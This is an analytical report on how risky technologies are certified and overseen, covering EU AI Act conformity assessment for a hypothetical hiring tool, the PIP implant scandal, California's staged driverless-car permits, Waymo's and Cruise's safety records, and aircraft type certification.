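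Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, show how much detail the official texts leave out. They worked with CertX, a Swiss certification company, to turn 38 laws, standards and guides into a scheme that an assessor could use. It has 139 objectives, such as choosing suitable performance measures, and 260 ways to show that a system meets them. The researchers also had to identify 95 technical test methods, because the texts do not make clear which tests to use. The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight but leaves fairness for a later version, so it would be a poor guide to assessing a hiring tool, whose main danger is discrimination.

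### Who does the checking

The European Commission's *Article 43* page specifies who carries out the assessment. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has judged competent to assess products and has reported to the Commission. The provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
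| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

If the rules applied today, no biometric provider could rely on harmonised standards to check its own system, because EN 18286 does not cover the technical requirements. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies, and member states are also late in setting up the arrangements for appointing these bodies.

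Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the Act's three steps for the provider's own check. No outsider has to review this check before the product goes on sale. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

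A notified body examines the same quality system and documentation, but it can also inspect the training data, demand more evidence and run its own tests. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no such audits follow the provider's own check. The provider must still keep its quality system running. A national authority can demand the documents at any time and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it will probably investigate only after something has gone wrong.

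The legislators limited outside checks because, according to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules), certifiers have experience of product safety, whereas uses such as hiring pose a different kind of risk. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-checking works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

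Regulation 2026/1744 strengthened conformity assessment for AI in regulated products. Under the original Act, an assessor following some of the older product laws could test the AI without examining how the company managed it. The Commission's first draft of the amendment would have corrected this but dropped the rules on examining the AI itself, an omission Jacobs and colleagues criticised. The final text requires assessors to examine both the AI and how the company manages it.

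After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, in digital form if it sells the system online. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A hiring tool normally has no number because the provider does the assessment itself. The provider also registers most Annex III systems in an EU database.

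### Duties that continue after the mark

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, repeating the process as evidence arrives from actual use. The CE mark is thus a checkpoint partway through a longer process, most of which the provider carries out alone.

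Certificates from notified bodies also expire. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, they last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for Annex III systems, and can be extended only after reassessment. But this affects few Annex III systems, since most never receive an outside certificate. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, signs its own declaration, which has no fixed expiry date.

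Article 72 requires the provider to collect evidence on how the system performs after sale, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool counts. Such discrimination is hard to notice because a rejected applicant doesn't see how the software ranked anyone else, and she and the employer may both suspect nothing.

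### A hiring tool and its new model

Suppose a company in Ghent sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, using a language model it rents from a much larger company. The software is high-risk because it profiles people. The Ghent company is the provider even though it did not train the model, and it will do its own conformity assessment.

The Ghent company first needs information from its supplier. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company, as provider, needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, breaching this duty can bring a fine. The company would be wise to insist on advance notice of any change to the model, because it will be responsible for the results.

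It then lists the risks. One is that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which would harm more women than men. The company tests 10,000 CVs that include a career break and 10,000 similar ones that do not. The tool shortlists 38% of the people with a break and 40% of the others. The gap is two percentage points, but allowing for chance, the true gap could be as large as about 3.4. The company had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to four points, so the tool passes. The Act does not set this limit, so the company has to be able to defend its choice.

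The company completes the other requirements, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool. It repeats the test every month as part of its monitoring.

Eight months later, the supplier retires the old model and offers a new one. The Ghent company needs a new conformity assessment only if the switch is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

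If the gap is still about two points on the new model and the other results hold, the company has a good case that it doesn't need a new assessment. If the gap rises to five points, the tool no longer meets the limit its assessment relied on, and the company must correct and reassess the tool before switching models.

Even the favourable result leaves some doubt about whether a new assessment is needed. A recital reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX calls for one after changes such as a new operating system or software architecture, and replacing the language model seems at least as big a change. A cautious lawyer would advise a new assessment, though others would argue against it by pointing to the unchanged test results. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

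The company could have reduced the doubt by stating in its original documentation that it would adopt new versions of the model if each passed the same tests. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment, although Article 43 makes this exemption explicit only for systems that keep learning after sale. Such a plan would resemble the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that no regulator would approve it in advance.

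The table applies the rules to other changes.

| Change | Does the tool need a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| A new layout for the results page | No, unless it makes human oversight harder |
| Learning from recruiters' choices, within limits set in the original assessment | No |
| Learning from recruiters' choices, which the original assessment did not mention | Yes, if this affects compliance, which is likely |
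| Ranking current staff for redundancy | Yes, because this is a new intended purpose |
| A change to the rented model that the supplier does not announce | It depends on the effect, which only the monthly test is likely to reveal |

The Ghent company decides for itself which row it is in. Answering "no" saves work, but the company would carry out any new assessment itself, so it saves less than a company that would have to pay a notified body and wait for the result.

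### Dates and costs

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They expected these delays to raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. In the meantime, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI inside them, if the bodies' competence has been checked. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

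If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without a conformity assessment, while a competing tool released a month later would need one. The older tool's provider would also have a reason to delay a major improvement, even one that made the tool safer, because it would end the exemption.

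Official cost forecasts vary with what they include. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study the Commission ordered for that assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A firm with ten high-risk products could spread that cost over all ten, at €19,300 to €33,000 each, but a start-up with one product could not. Mills (2026), in the trade news article *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system.

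The benefits are even less certain. No provider has had to comply with the high-risk rules yet, so there are no outcome data to show whether systems that pass a conformity assessment harm fewer people than those that do not. However, the EU has used notified bodies for other products for decades, and one of their failures is unusually well documented.

### What a notified body missed at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that surgeons gave to hundreds of thousands of women. The implants carried a CE mark, and their notified body was the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court sentenced PIP's founder to prison in 2013.

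TÜV Rheinland had examined the implant's design documents and PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants themselves examined. The design it approved may well have been sound, but the implants PIP was making did not follow that design.

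Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left national law to determine when a notified body must compensate patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts disagreed for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

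The EU also changed the law with its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. The regulation also sets stricter conditions for becoming a notified body.

The AI Act adopts only some of this. A notified body that assesses a biometric system must carry out periodic audits and may test the system again, but the Act does not require the audits to be unannounced. National authorities can make surprise inspections but have no fixed schedule for them. A dishonest AI provider could deceive an assessor more easily than PIP did, by submitting one model for assessment and running a cheaper one for customers. But a notified body could also check more easily, by opening an ordinary customer account, sending the test cases from the original assessment and comparing the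 answers.

PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it does not show how often notified bodies fail. But it weakens the assumption that an outside assessor who has approved a company's documents knows what the company sells. For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company will even have approved the documents.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The EU presents the Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue that the Act wrongly equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act, a system may go on sale once someone with the relevant expertise judges its remaining risks acceptable. They argue that people's trust in a system also depends, among other things, on their experience of it and their trust in the institution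 that uses it. After reviewing research on AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU is overselling what the Act can do. People may end up trusting AI systems too much or too little.

Under the Ghent company's limit of four percentage points, a tool with a gap of 3.9 points and a tool with no gap would carry the same CE mark, although the second deserves more reliance. No job applicants helped to choose the limit. Harmonised standards may eventually settle such questions, but the public can see little of how the standards bodies work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make that process more open.

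Defenders of the Act can reply that a law needs a definite threshold, because a regulator can ban a product for missing a stated requirement but not for deserving only moderate trust. The CE mark on other products, such as kettles, has never meant that they are the best available. Laux and his co-authors were also writing about the Commission's draft. The final Act gives people subject to some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, which may help them judge whether a particular system deserves their trust. These are good defences of the requirements but weaker defences of the mark. Employers would be less likely to treat the mark as proof that a hiring tool is fair if the EU described it as a company's declaration that its product's risks are acceptable.

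The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment promised simplification, but she calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. The amendment did keep the core requirements, so a company that found them excessive in 2025 will probably still find them excessive in 2027.

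The European Parliament and Council respond that companies needed more time because they could not follow standards that did not exist. The amendment also made substantive changes, including a narrower definition of a safety component, the removal of machinery and simpler paperwork for smaller companies. Other critics fear that the EU is conceding too much. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

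Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on when the standards arrive. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards and other guidance, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Under the final law, the rules start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards arrive by mid-2027, providers will have several months to apply them. If they are late again, the Ghent company will have to defend its four-point limit without a standard.

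## Staged permits for driverless cars and the cost of waiting

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs three permits in turn. The first lets it test cars with a human driver on board, the second lets it test them with nobody at the wheel, and the third lets it carry the public. The company has to convince the state at every step, whereas the maker of a hiring tool in the EU can approve its own product. The state can also narrow or revoke a permit later. The best-known estimate of the harm done by caution is also about driverless cars. Human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, so if a safer car is delayed, some people will die in crashes it would have prevented.

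### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, who can take over if something goes wrong, and another 50,000 without one before it applies to serve the public. Autonomous heavy trucks, which California previously barred, need 500,000 miles in each phase.

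The company must also submit a safety case. Covington & Burling's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV may hire outside experts to review it. Before issuing the final permit, the DMV must notify the public and find that the company has done enough testing to show that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules do not define unreasonable risk, so the most important condition depends on the DMV's judgement, even though the mileage requirement is fixed.

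A permit covers only certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which engineers call the operational design domain. The DMV must modify the permit for seven kinds of change, including new days of operation, which means more test miles and paperwork. In November 2025, for example, the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo then had to file the new map with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services separately.

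The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without revoking the permit. A regulator whose only sanction is a total ban may hesitate to use it over a moderate problem. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The rules may not last in this form, because the Teamsters union has promised to sue and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

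### European type approval and American self-certification

In the EU, a manufacturer asks a national authority to approve a type of vehicle. Under rules from 2022, the authority examines the driving system's design, the test results and the company's safety management. Approval is valid throughout the EU, although local authorities still influence where a service may run. The rules initially capped production at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, which added a stage to an otherwise nearly one-time certification. They also include a suggested target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

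*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes basing type approval on an estimate of residual risk. Assessors would list the situations a car may meet, such as a cyclist swerving around a parked van. For each one, they would multiply how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and the likely severity of the injuries, then add up the results. They could compare the total with the risk from a modern human-driven car, or from whatever transport system the new one replaces. Like a safety case, the estimate leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

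In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards without needing federal approval in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls. The standards cover matters such as brakes and crash protection, but Fraade-Blanar points out in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that they do not address automated driving systems. A company can therefore certify that its car protects passengers in a crash without showing that the software can drive. NHTSA invites companies to publish safety self-assessments, but Covington notes that these are voluntary and that the agency does not approve or comment on them.

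| | California | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before public use | The DMV, plus the utilities commission for taxis | A national approval authority | The manufacturer |
| What the decision covers | One company's cars in stated conditions | A type of vehicle | The vehicle, but not its ability to drive itself |
| Required test mileage | 50,000 miles in each of two phases for ordinary cars | No fixed figure | None |
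| Main remedy afterwards | Limits on the fleet, suspension or revocation | Withdrawal of approval, or recall | Recall |

### What failure-free miles prove

The limit of 3/n used earlier for Utah's prescriptions comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

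(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They treated each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

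Showing that the cars are better is much harder. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of proving a difference. Injuries are more common, so the equivalent test for them would take 161 million miles.

California's 50,000-mile requirement is small by comparison. Driving that far without a crash would show only that a car's crash rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, while the rate for human drivers is about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as a human would still have a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. The mileage rule can screen out very unsafe cars, but nearly all the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

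Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, tests in difficult situations and pilot studies, but they expect uncertainty to remain even after these. They conclude that regulation "cannot take a one-shot approach" and that regulators should plan from the start to learn from the cars' use. One precedent they draw on is the staged licensing of medicines that Eichler and colleagues proposed.

### How slow expansion limits the harm

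Staging puts the 3/n limit to a different use. Suppose a company has completed n miles without an injury crash and wants to drive m more under the same conditions. If the true rate is no higher than 3/n, the expected number of injury crashes in the next stage is at most

m × 3/n = 3m/n

After a million miles without a crash, another million would bring at most three expected crashes, and another 100 million would bring at most 300. The company does not yet know how safe its cars are, but it can limit the damage if they turn out to be unsafe by limiting how many more miles they drive.

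A regulator could make this a rule by limiting each stage to a third of the clean miles already driven, which keeps the limit at one expected crash per stage. Growing from 50,000 miles to 275 million would then take 30 stages. If the regulator accepted three expected crashes per stage, the company could double its total each time and would need only 13 stages. These expected crash figures are pessimistic, since most cars with a clean record are better than the worst rate the record allows. After a crash, the record is no longer clean, and the company has to stop and recalculate with a higher worst-case rate.

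The calculation fails when the next miles differ from the last ones. According to Waymo, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where it operates and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a driverless car's risk rose in the same proportion, a company moving from Phoenix to San Francisco would face a limit of about 10m/n. The true multiple could be larger, because the car may perform poorly in conditions that hardly trouble people, such as steep hills or fog.

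Software updates are a harder problem because companies release them so often. An update that improves left turns may make the car worse at noticing a child behind a bus. Strictly, the count of miles driven returns to zero with every release. Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by simulating situations recorded on earlier drives and testing the new version in them, but they are then relying on the simulation as well as the miles.

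Cars with the same software can also fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at or near dark traffic lights and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. Even ten million miles of ordinary driving provide little evidence about how a fleet will behave in such an event.

### How Waymo approves new software

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo checks to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. One compares the car's ability to avoid collisions in simulated conflicts with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the road. Another compares the car's predicted crash rate with that of human drivers. Others cover cyberattacks, traffic laws, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

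Each method has a responsible expert, who writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, much as an FDA change control plan sets its pass marks in advance.

The board decides whether and how to release a version. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total miles, and allocate fewer of them to a city where the evidence is weaker. The mileage cap serves the same purpose as m in the calculation above. Waymo thus stages each update internally, in addition to the stages the state requires.

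The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. They combine the twelve results by judgement, and no criterion automatically blocks a release, though single events have blocked releases. This flexibility is reasonable for a system too complicated to reduce to one number, but outsiders can't tell how demanding the process is. All three levels of decision-makers work for Waymo, and so does the reviewer who checks the safety case for bias.

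Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a driverless car is ready to deploy. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, similarly found that participants could collect plenty of evidence but had no generally effective way to decide when they had enough.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. It shows its confidence intervals only as error bars on charts. The counts and intervals in this table are calculated from its published percentages, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

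| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Seven of the Waymo crashes injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes.

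Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, using methods from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. They compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That correction is uncertain, but removing it would only lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

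The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Including them is right for estimating how Waymo affects a city's total injuries, but a sober, careful driver cannot conclude that a Waymo is five times safer than she is. Waymo says nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. An insurance study by Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, offers a partial substitute. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, which tend to have better safety features.

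The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The injury result closely matches Waymo's own. The size of the advantage in less serious crashes is much less certain and depends partly on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report.

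Neither analysis can show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The cars have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but RAND's human death rate includes such crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison.

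The totals also combine many software versions, so they are better evidence about Waymo's methods than about its latest release. Its recalls, which usually mean software updates, show that faults still get through. It issued the first in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed through Phoenix. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars that could hit chains and gates, and that December it recalled about 3,000 that might drive past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 times that autumn when Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, including five after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so the injury figures don't include them.

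### What Cruise did not tell the regulator

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

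Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension returned Cruise to the first stage, in which it could test only with safety drivers.

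Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show it but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials at some meetings from seeing it clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging did not point it out. The company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

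The permits let the DMV act quickly once it had the facts, without having to prove a defect in court or ban every company's cars. But it got the facts late because it depended on Cruise to supply them, much as TÜV Rheinland depended on PIP's documents. The 3m/n limit has the same weakness, since a company that hides one failure can make its next stage look far safer than it is.

Missing mileage data causes a less obvious version of this problem. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate, because federal rules do not require companies to report how far their cars drive. California's 2026 rules require mileage reports, and the state now also collects data on hard braking and on cars that get stuck, which can reveal trouble before anyone is hurt.

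### What waiting costs

RAND returned to driverless cars in 2017, this time worried that regulators would demand too much. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents the model behind their calculations. A user chooses how soon the cars go on sale, how quickly people adopt them, how much safer they become and how much people drive. The model estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars, but it does not predict any of the user's inputs.

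RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two example scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. Drivers adopt these faster, within 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 combinations of assumptions, early release always saved more lives in the long term, and in most cases it also saved more in the short term.

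Almost none of the difference in lives saved comes from the early cars. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and cover 1% of miles would save 37 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would save more than 26,000. Early release is valuable in the model because the cars improve by driving and reach wide use sooner.

Some evidence supports that second assumption. Waymo's cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in their first 71.1 million driverless miles, or 0.48 per million. Over the next 200 million miles the rate was about 0.23, though some of the fall may be due to a different mix of cities or changes in how Waymo counts. But the cars became far safer than human drivers without wide use. All of Waymo's driverless miles amount to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. *The Enemy of Good* finds that waiting causes few or no extra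 deaths if cars can improve quickly without widespread deployment. It dismisses that condition as implausible, but Waymo's record makes it look considerably more plausible.

The most permissive policy would also be hard to apply, because a regulator could not know when a car had passed. By RAND's formula, it would take about 51 billion test miles to show that a car causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. RAND concedes that there is no accepted method for measuring whether a car has reached a given level of safety.

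Public reaction could cancel the benefit as well. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one. Groves warned in 2017 that if early deaths caught people unprepared, "maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years," as Consumer Watchdog reported. Suppose each year of delay costs about the same number of lives. Waiting five years would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a 20-year freeze by more than 25 percentage points. The Cruise case suggests the danger is smaller than that. It ended one company's taxi service, but Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Kalra herself thought the right policy lay somewhere between the extremes. (Her husband was president of a driverless vehicle company at the time, which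 RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

Counting the total number of deaths also ignores who dies. If driverless cars reduced 100 deaths to 90, some of those 90 could be people whom a human driver would not have hit. In a benefit-risk determination for a medical device, the patient who takes the risk usually also stands to benefit, but a pedestrian doesn't benefit from the ride and has not agreed to the risk. Some passengers may also be less safe, since a driver whose own risk is half the average would face 80% more risk in a car that is only 10% safer than average.

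This objection is strong against releasing cars that are 10% better than human drivers, but much weaker at the safety level Waymo reports, where pedestrians seem to benefit more than almost anyone. RAND's policies did not include Waymo and California's approach, in which a company starts with a few hundred cars in one city and expands as the record improves. This approach gives up some of the lives that early mass adoption might save, but it provides most of the learning with a small fraction of the exposure. However, the expected harm from delay grows as the evidence of safety improves. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would hold in a new city, every month spent waiting for a permit there results in injuries that its cars would have prevented.

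## Aircraft certification and machine learning

Aviation is the strongest case for certification. US car makers certify their own vehicles, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, which can take five to nine years for a new type. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. Certification explains only part of this record, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how it can fail when a maker changes an approved design. Certification is also poorly suited to machine learning, because it relies on engineers specifying in advance what each part should do.

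### How an aircraft gets its certificate

A type certificate approves a design, which may be used for thousands of aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases, starting with the maker's application.

The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules that this design must meet. For example, an airliner's windscreen must withstand a four-pound bird at cruising speed, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. It can also grant an exemption or accept an equally safe alternative.

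Next, the maker drafts plans for showing compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. For example, it might test the windscreen by firing dead chickens at it, but use calculations to show that a bracket is strong enough. The FAA agrees beforehand what counts as a pass, as the FDA does with change control plans.

During testing, FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, since a successful test of a different aircraft would prove nothing about the design. The FAA also oversees flight tests, and it issues the type certificate once it has verified that the design meets every rule in the certification basis.

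The factory needs a separate production certificate, for which the FAA audits the maker's quality system and its control of suppliers. This guards against what happened at PIP, whose implants did not follow the approved design, but it can fail. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that hold the panel in place.

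A type certificate does not expire, but the maker must keep supplying maintenance instructions and reporting certain failures. If the FAA finds a design unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the aircraft without a specified inspection, repair or change of procedure.

### One failure in a billion hours

Airliner rules require a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation made decades ago. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

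1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, such as losing all control of the tail, not to the aircraft as a whole. Less serious failures have looser targets.

| Worst effect of the failure | Target probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | D |
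| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | C |
| Hazardous: serious injury or death of a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | B |
| Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | A |

The third column uses the 3/n limit from the section on driverless cars. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to complete 3 billion hours. Even if all 38.7 million airline flights in 2025 had been on aircraft of the same design and lasted two hours each, reaching that total would take 39 years at the same rate. A programme of 3,000 test hours can reveal frequent faults, but it is far too short to show that catastrophic ones are as rare as the target requires.

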